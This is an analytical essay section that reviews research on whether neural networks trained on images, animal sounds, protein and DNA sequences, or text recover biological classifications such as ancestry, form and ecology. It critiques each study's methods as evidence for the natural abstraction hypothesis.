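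The features that rarely reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them did little harm. As a group, they occupied much the same region of the embedding space whatever the seed. If two surveyors map a field, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and northwest, none of their directions match, but each can work out the other's measurements. The same was true of the biologists who scored animals on "milk" and on "matched". Two autoencoders can therefore capture the same information even when their features don't match one by one.

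The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it trains on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one designed to train on 500 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one set of tests, 2% of features closely matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens generally rebuilt the embeddings almost as well. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will eventually match as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions use the same features, which is what someone testing for natural abstractions would want to find out.

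### How independent are the networks?

Networks are less independent than you would expect from their number. The 204 pairs that Gröger and colleagues tested came from 12 language models in three families and 17 vision models in five, so there are only 15 combinations of families. Even across families, most of these models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and many learned from text and pictures from the internet.

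People also chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. If a photographer centres a picture on a dolphin and captions it "dolphin", a vision model and a language model may both learn to treat dolphins as a group because the photographer already did. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people, and that computer hardware favours some designs over others. Either could make networks more alike.

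Two networks that differ only in their seeds learned from the same data, like the two students with the same textbook, so their agreement is weak evidence that a concept is natural. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is stronger evidence because their inputs differ, though both sets of inputs came from people. The models of matter depend less on human perception, since many learned from simulations of atoms. But several of those models learned from the same simulations, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that sharing them made the models more alike.

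### Similar arrangements and shared categories

Even if two networks were fully independent, we would still need to know what their embeddings represented. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises this problem using an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when they see a dog or a horse in poor light. We might say that the state represents dogs and sometimes occurs in error, or that it correctly represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light". We can't tell which description is right from the state's causes alone.

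Finding the same state in a second brain wouldn't show what the state represents, because both brains could make the same mistake. Similarly, two networks might place dolphins near tuna because both respond to fins, or because both respond to blue water in the background. Their neighbour scores could be identical in either case. Landau and Keren suggest examining how the rest of a network uses a state and what the state helps the network do.

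They conclude that agreement between networks doesn't establish that the networks are approaching a single underlying reality. They allow the weaker conclusion that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. A defender of natural abstractions could accept this but would still have to show that the structures come from the world and not just from the shared data.

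Similar arrangements also don't tell us where one category ends and another begins. Suppose two networks place ten plants in a line by height, from 1 metre to 10 metres, with the same spacing. Every measure of representational similarity would give a perfect score. Yet one network might treat everything above 3 metres as a tree, and the other everything above 6 metres, so they would disagree about three of the ten plants. In the example with 16 categories, by contrast, the networks agreed completely about the categories but scored only 0.16. So researchers have to test a network on mammals and fish to find out whether it distinguishes them.

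## Which classification do neural networks trained on organisms recover?

Researchers can find out which classification a neural network follows by giving it organisms whose ancestry, form and way of life are known, and checking which ones it places close together. They also have to check what the network was trained on. If its training labels named each animal's family, it is unsurprising that the network groups animals by family, because it could have learned those groups from the labels.

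### Birds by sight

In *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, Sun (2026) trained a network to identify more than 10,000 bird species from pictures. The only labels were species names, treated as a flat list, so they didn't indicate that two thrushes are more closely related than a thrush and a penguin. The network correctly identified 87.6% of the pictures in a separate validation set.

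To identify a bird, the network measures 512 visual features and combines them using a different set of weights for each species. Sun used each species' weights as its embedding. Species that look alike tend to need similar weights, even though training rewards the network only for telling them apart.

Sun then joined similar species into a tree and looked for branches in which more than 85% of the species belonged to one family. There were 391, which together included 474 outliers (species from other families). The network had therefore recovered much of the standard classification, but these figures make the match look closer than it is. Birds have only about 250 families, so some families must be split across several branches, and splitting a family doesn't add outliers.

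Many of the outliers look like birds they are only distantly related to. The network placed tinamous, which are related to ostriches and emus, among the landfowl, the order that includes chickens and quails. It placed swifts beside swallows, and penguins near auks and petrels. Sun points out that penguins' dense, scale-like feathers look quite different from those of auks and petrels, so the network was probably responding to overall shape as well as texture.

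Sun's network also placed buttonquails among the landfowl, beside the quails they resemble. Wilson and Kemp's study of folk names did not settle whether a classifier without human eyes would also group organisms by form, and this one did. The test isn't completely independent, because people took the photographs with cameras designed for human eyes, but the network had no human brain and no folk tradition to learn from.

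The kind of picture also affected the results. Many extinct species clustered together, probably because their pictures showed skeletons or artists' reconstructions. Sun removed all the extinct species and some recently named ones, 249 in total, from later analyses. Backgrounds are less of a concern, since maps of which parts of each picture influenced the network mostly highlighted the bird.

### Are inherited and convergent traits separate?

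Sun also measured the phylogenetic signal in the embeddings of 198 species on a dated evolutionary tree. The measure, K, compares how alike relatives are with how alike they would be if their traits had drifted randomly along the branches of the tree. Random drift gives a value of 1. The embeddings had a K of 0.415, so relatives were less alike than drift would make them, as we would expect if distant relatives had often evolved similar forms.

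K doesn't fall to zero when there is no signal, so a score of 0.415 indicates a weaker signal than it might seem to. Sun shuffled the species' names 999 times, and the highest score from a shuffle was 0.363. The real score was higher than all of these, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it was only slightly above the highest.

The paper also claims that inherited and convergent traits are "inherently orthogonal in the natural world", meaning they vary in separate directions. Sun searched the embeddings for the direction in which relatives were most alike, then for the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The first direction had a K of 2.08, far above the overall score. Sun reasons that if the network had mixed inherited and convergent traits, all the directions would have had similar scores.

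The method looks for the direction with the strongest signal first, so some of the difference between directions comes from the search. Even with shuffled names, the first direction reached a K of up to 1.33, although the overall score never exceeded 0.363. The right angles between directions also come from the search.

The first direction is also the best predictor of how the birds live. It accounts for 32% of the variation in their main lifestyle, such as swimming or perching, 27% in their feeding niche and 25% in their habitat, and no other direction accounts for more in any of these. This is hard to reconcile with a clean separation between ancestry and ecology, but it doesn't prove that the direction contains convergent traits, because relatives often live in similar ways.

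Another, more basic difficulty is that a single trait can be both inherited and convergent. A dolphin's flipper, for example, is inherited as a forelimb and convergent as a paddle, so a network's representation of its shape would be hard to attribute to only ancestry or convergence.

### Beetles by sight

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, using 13,887 pictures of pinned rove beetles from 44 genera, all seen from above. These standardized pictures lack most of the differences in background and posture that can mislead a network trained on wildlife photographs.

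The researchers averaged each network's embeddings for each genus, treated each number in the average as a trait that drifts over time, and inferred the most probable evolutionary tree. They then counted the splits it shared with a reference tree. A split is the division of the genera into two groups made by cutting an internal branch, and a fully resolved tree of 44 genera has 41 splits.

| Network | Main training task | Splits shared with the reference tree |
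|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Matching views of the same picture | 8 |
| DINOv3 | Matching views of the same picture | 6 |
| DINO | Matching views of the same picture | 2 |
| BioCLIP | Matching pictures with taxonomic names | 2 |
| EVA-02 | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 1 |
| BEiT v2 | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 0 |

Two random trees of this size would usually share no splits, so eight is well above chance, but the best network still missed four-fifths of the splits. The measure is strict. In the worst case, moving one genus from one end of a tree to the other removes every shared split, so a tree with a low score may still show many of the broader relationships correctly.

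BioCLIP's low score is surprising because BioCLIP was the only one of the seven networks designed for biology, and its training included the names of orders, families and genera. DINOv2 learned from general images without any such labels and scored better. Training on taxonomic labels evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will recover the evolutionary tree, at least for a group as specialised as rove beetles.

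Liu and colleagues then trained DINOv2 further on the beetles. Training it on which specimens belonged to the same genus raised the score to nine splits. Repeated runs without this training had averaged 8.6, with a spread of about 1.7, so the gain could easily be noise. Adding written descriptions of each genus's colour, legs, antennae and other parts raised the score to 11. An AI model drafted these descriptions and specialists corrected them. Describing a beetle requires choosing which features to mention, so the extra splits may partly reflect what entomologists already know about beetles.

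The final tree also placed two genera, *Gabronthus* and *Heterothops*, closer together than the reference tree does. A tree built from one mitochondrial gene gave a similar result, but this may not support the network's placement, because the two genera's sequences were not especially similar overall and two matching changes in the protein had a large influence on the gene tree. As with prestin in dolphins and bats, similarities in form and in a gene can both suggest a grouping that doesn't reflect ancestry.

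### How much did the labels supply?

In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to BioCLIP on far more data, using 214 million pictures of organisms from about 952,000 taxonomic groups. They matched each picture with text that could include the organism's common name, scientific name and place in seven ranks, from kingdom to species.

This text contained no information about the organisms' habitats or beak shapes. But as the researchers added training data, freshwater fish separated from other fish in plots of the embeddings. Darwin's finches, Galápagos birds known for their varied beaks, lined up roughly by beak size. The general-purpose network that BioCLIP 2 started from showed neither pattern clearly.

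Taxonomy already contains a lot of information about ecology, so a network that learned only taxonomy can look as if it also discovered ecology. Suppose that 90% of the fish species in each family live in the same kind of water. A network that had learned only to group fish by family would then seem to sort them by habitat with 90% accuracy. Similarly, the finches' genera differ in their typical beaks. Gu and colleagues attribute these patterns to the hierarchical labels. A stronger test would use only families that include both freshwater and marine fish, or only finches within one genus.

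The researchers also trained the network with some of the labels removed, using a smaller set of 10 million pictures. When it learned from scientific names alone, its score on FishNet, a test of predicting ecological traits such as habitat from pictures of fish, fell by only 1.3 points. But a scientific name includes the genus, so *Geospiza magnirostris* and *Geospiza fortis* still share a word that links two of the finches. The small drop therefore may not mean that the higher ranks hardly matter.

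In another version, the researchers replaced the names with a separate category for each taxonomic group, and performance fell on every test. That version removed the shared words, but it also changed the training method and made the network much harder to train, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. A more informative test would keep the original method and replace each species' name with a random string of letters.

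Comparisons with other networks provide better evidence. On FishNet, the network that BioCLIP 2 started from scored 27.9%, the first BioCLIP 30.1%, DINOv2 37.4% and BioCLIP 2 39.8%. DINOv2 came close to the top score without taxonomic labels, so a network can get most of this information about habitat from pictures alone. However, each score came from a separate classifier trained on the network's embeddings. The scores therefore show that the embeddings contain information about habitat, but not that the network groups fish by habitat.

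Sun's results on birds also suggest that a network doesn't need hierarchical labels to detect similar ways of life. If anything, training on such labels should separate swifts from swallows, because they belong to different orders.

BioCLIP 2 also kept information that its labels did not contain. With more data, it became better at telling males from females and young animals from adults, even though animals of the same species shared a label and training might have erased these differences. It also became better at recognising a species regardless of sex or life stage.

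Gu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Training penalises a difference between two robins if it makes one of them look more like another species. If the species are already well separated, training barely penalises a difference at right angles to the directions that distinguish them. The network can therefore store "robin" in one set of directions and "juvenile" in another, much as one learner in the toy world can represent both lineage and habitat. Their theorem also shows that training can favour these right angles, which is another reason not to assume that right angles in an embedding come from nature.

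### Whales and birds by sound

*Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations* (Rincón Yepes, 2026) compares organisms by sound instead of pictures, using 1,754 recordings of 32 marine mammals and 607 of 20 birds. For each network, it measures how closely the distances between species' average embeddings follow the time since the species separated. The baseline is MFCC, a standard set of sound measurements that doesn't require a trained network.

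| Method | Learned from | Whales and dolphins | With seals and walrus | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Labelled sounds of many kinds | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| CLAP | Sounds with written descriptions | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| BEATs-bio | Further training on animal sounds | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| BirdNET | Labelled calls of about 6,000 bird species | not tested | not tested | 0.36 |
| MFCC | No training | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

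The correlations for whales and dolphins are very high, but they may depend heavily on one division. Six of the 26 species are baleen whales, and the other 20 are toothed whales, including dolphins. These two groups are the most distant relatives in the set, and many of their calls are very different. A network that did little more than separate them could still produce a high correlation. Measuring the correlation within the toothed whales alone would show how much finer structure the network recovers.

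When seals and the walrus were included, CLAP first divided the species by pitch. It grouped the bearded seal and the harp seal with the low-pitched baleen whales instead of with the other seals. It placed the bearded seal especially close to the northern right whale, although their lineages separated about 90 million years ago. The leopard seal and the Weddell seal, which separated only about 10 million years ago, were far apart.

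Rincón Yepes tested whether pitch could explain the overall link with ancestry. Correcting for each species' dominant pitch barely changed CLAP's correlation, from 0.410 to 0.404. But the pitch measurements are unreliable. The paper marks eight of them as probably too low because the old recordings could not capture higher sounds. Five of those eight, including those for the spinner dolphin and the narwhal, are 59 or 60 Hz. Mains electricity in North America runs at 60 Hz, so the method may have measured electrical hum instead of the animal.

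Recording conditions are a wider problem, because recordings of related species often come from the same expeditions, which used the same equipment. A recorder's sampling rate limits the highest pitch it can capture, and differences in this rate correlated with evolutionary distance at 0.36. A network could therefore place two whales together partly because they were recorded with the same equipment. Rincón Yepes thinks this effect is too small to explain the results within whales and dolphins, but the correction for pitch did not also correct for sampling rate.

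BirdNET, which was trained to tell bird species apart, scored lower than the general models at recovering birds' ancestry, though with only 20 species the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason for the lower score is that learning to separate species pushes close relatives apart. But Sun's network learned to separate species too, and it still kept many families together. BirdNET also differs from the other networks in its design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

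None of the methods found a reliable link with ancestry among the 11 passerines (songbirds and their relatives) in the sample. This resembles Boster's finding that people agreed with ornithologists less about passerines than about other birds. But many passerines learn their songs from other birds, which would weaken the link with ancestry for a different reason, and 11 species are too few to settle the question.

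### Proteins and DNA

Networks trained on genetic sequences should be more likely to recover ancestry than those trained on pictures or sounds, since biologists build most modern evolutionary trees from such sequences. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, usually by predicting hidden or upcoming ones. In *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training teaches the models how proteins are related.

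The researchers gave each protein to a model, measured the distances between the embeddings and used them to join the proteins into a tree. They compared the results with 1,533 trees from TreeBase, a database of published evolutionary trees, and 9,586 from TreeFam, a database of trees for animal gene families. In the table, 0 means a tree matches the reference and 1 means the two share no splits.

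| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alignment and tree-building software | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Counting positions that differ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ProGen2-Large | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ESM2 (650 million parameters) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Phyla's design, trained to fill in hidden amino acids | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Evo 2 (a DNA model) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ProGen2-XLarge | 0.86 | 0.82 |

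On TreeBase, every protein language model tested did worse than simply counting the positions at which two sequences differ. On TreeFam, most did better than counting, but all did much worse than the standard software. The comparison may favor that software, because biologists generally use similar methods to make the reference trees. Such a bias would not explain why the models did worse than counting on TreeBase. Larger models weren't reliably better, since ProGen2-XLarge did worse than ProGen2-Large.

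Phyla, the researchers' own model, reads several proteins together and learns from sets of four. Training rewards it for placing the proteins so that the correct division into two pairs has the smallest total distance. The researchers determined the correct pairings by lining up the sequences and counting the positions that matched.

Both the training task and the design mattered. When the researchers trained the same design to fill in hidden amino acids instead, it did much worse. A version trained on the original task but without the layers that relate each amino acid to the rest of its own protein did about as badly, scoring 0.86 on TreeBase and 0.78 on TreeFam. Training ESM2 on the original task brought no meaningful gain. A model can therefore predict amino acids well without arranging proteins by descent. This is a useful example for the natural abstraction hypothesis because ancestry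 explains much of what related proteins share, yet a model that predicts each protein separately may gain little from representing ancestry.

Ektefaie and colleagues limit their conclusion to standard ways of using these models, which compare whole embeddings. A small part of an embedding could still encode ancestry while other information dominates the distances. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, reported such a case in Evo 2. Across more than 2,400 species of bacteria, the company found a set of directions in which distances correlated at 0.98 with distances on the evolutionary tree.

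*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-day attempt to reproduce this result with 2,458 species of bacteria.

| Distance between embeddings | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct angle | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbouring species | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle within directions chosen to match the tree | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproduction found the same general pattern, but a much weaker correlation between embedding distance and evolutionary distance. Embedding distance accounts for about 96% of the variation in evolutionary distance in Goodfire's result (a correlation of 0.98) and about 25% in the reproduction (0.504). Goodfire's test in the last row was also harder, because it checked the directions on branches of the tree that weren't used to choose them. The reproduction used all its species for both steps. Those species were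 whatever bacteria were in three files, so they may cover the tree unevenly, which may explain part of the gap.

The score in the last row also measures something different from the others. Researchers chose those directions using the evolutionary tree, so a high score shows that someone who already has the tree can find it in Evo 2. A learner with only the embeddings would have no basis for choosing those directions.

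Evo 2 may not have worked out bacterial ancestry from DNA alone, because the DNA used in the second phase of its training contained tags giving each organism's lineage, from its domain downwards. *Poisoning the Genome* also describes these tags in the same data. The reproduction left the tags out when it tested the model, but the model may already have learned from them.

Even without tags, a model could track ancestry through simple features of a genome. Bacteria differ in their proportions of the four DNA letters, and relatives tend to have similar proportions. Both teams averaged embeddings from many parts of each genome, which would preserve these differences. Researchers could test whether Evo 2 represents more than this by comparing bacteria that have similar proportions but belong to distant branches.

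### Animals in text

Language models learn about animals mostly from what people have written, so we should expect them to reproduce human classifications. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared language models with Italian speakers. The models and the people gave largely different examples of the same categories. But when given ten of the people's examples, the models almost always chose the right category for animals, and did so less reliably for furnishings and hobbies.

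This resembles the difference Betz and Coley found in children between what comes easily to mind and what they can work out. Two learners can share a category such as "bird" and still think of different birds first. The paper suggests that models do well on animals because texts often state facts such as "a lion is a mammal", while fewer texts explain what counts as a hobby.

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested two models that take both pictures and text and found that, like people, they usually chose what psychologists call basic-level names, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "terrier". How often they did so differed between living and non-living things, as it does in people. The models learned to name things from text that people wrote, so their preference is only weak evidence that the basic level is natural.

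*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) reports that language models scored 67.7 points higher on taxonomic classification than on a task that required ecological reasoning. The models often confused neighbouring categories of extinction risk, such as "endangered" and "vulnerable". This gap doesn't show that the models organise animals by ancestry, because a model can recall a species' family from memory but has to apply numerical rules about falling populations and shrinking ranges to judge its extinction risk.

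### Do the networks agree with one another?

The kind of input strongly affects which classification a network's groupings resemble. Networks trained on pictures tend to group animals by form, and by ancestry or ecology only as far as appearance reveals them. Those trained on sounds group animals by a mixture of pitch and ancestry, though recording conditions make it hard to tell how much each contributes. Protein and DNA sequences contain the most information about ancestry, but models trained to predict them don't necessarily group organisms by it. Networks trained on text tend to follow whichever classification the writers used, which for animals is often the scientific one.

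These results compare networks with classifications that people made, but the natural abstraction hypothesis is about whether learners agree with one another. A modest match with biologists is little evidence about that. DINOv2's beetle tree shared eight of its 41 splits with the reference tree, and DINOv3's shared six, so the two networks' trees could have had anywhere from no splits to 39 in common. If they had 39, the networks would have found nearly the same classification of beetles, one that entomologists don't use.

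A close match with the same classification does force some agreement. If two networks' distances each have a correlation of 0.82 with evolutionary distance, as CLAP's and BEATs-bio's did for whales and dolphins, then their correlation with each other must be at least

0.82² − (1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.34.

With the seals and walrus included, the two networks' correlations with ancestry were only 0.41 and 0.44. Their correlation with each other could then be anything from strongly negative to almost perfect, so researchers would have to measure it directly.

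In *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, Wu (2026) directly compared the embeddings of GenomeOcean, a model trained on DNA from environmental samples around the world, with those of Evo 2, which a different team had trained. Wu found a strong linear correspondence, meaning that a fixed set of weighted sums can convert one model's embeddings into a good approximation of the other's.

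The correspondence between the two models is better evidence that different learners agree than either model's resemblance to an evolutionary tree. But both models learned from large amounts of microbial DNA, and they might correspond because both track something simple, such as the proportions of the four DNA letters. The correspondence also doesn't show that they divide microbes into the same groups.

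A network trained on pictures and one trained on DNA would be more independent, and tinamous would be a good test case. Sun's network put them with landfowl, while a DNA network that had learned their ancestry should put them with ostriches and emus. That disagreement wouldn't count against the hypothesis, any more than the one between the naturalist and the geneticist in the toy world. It would be more of a problem if several networks, trained on the same pictures and equally good at identifying the birds, each put tinamous somewhere different.
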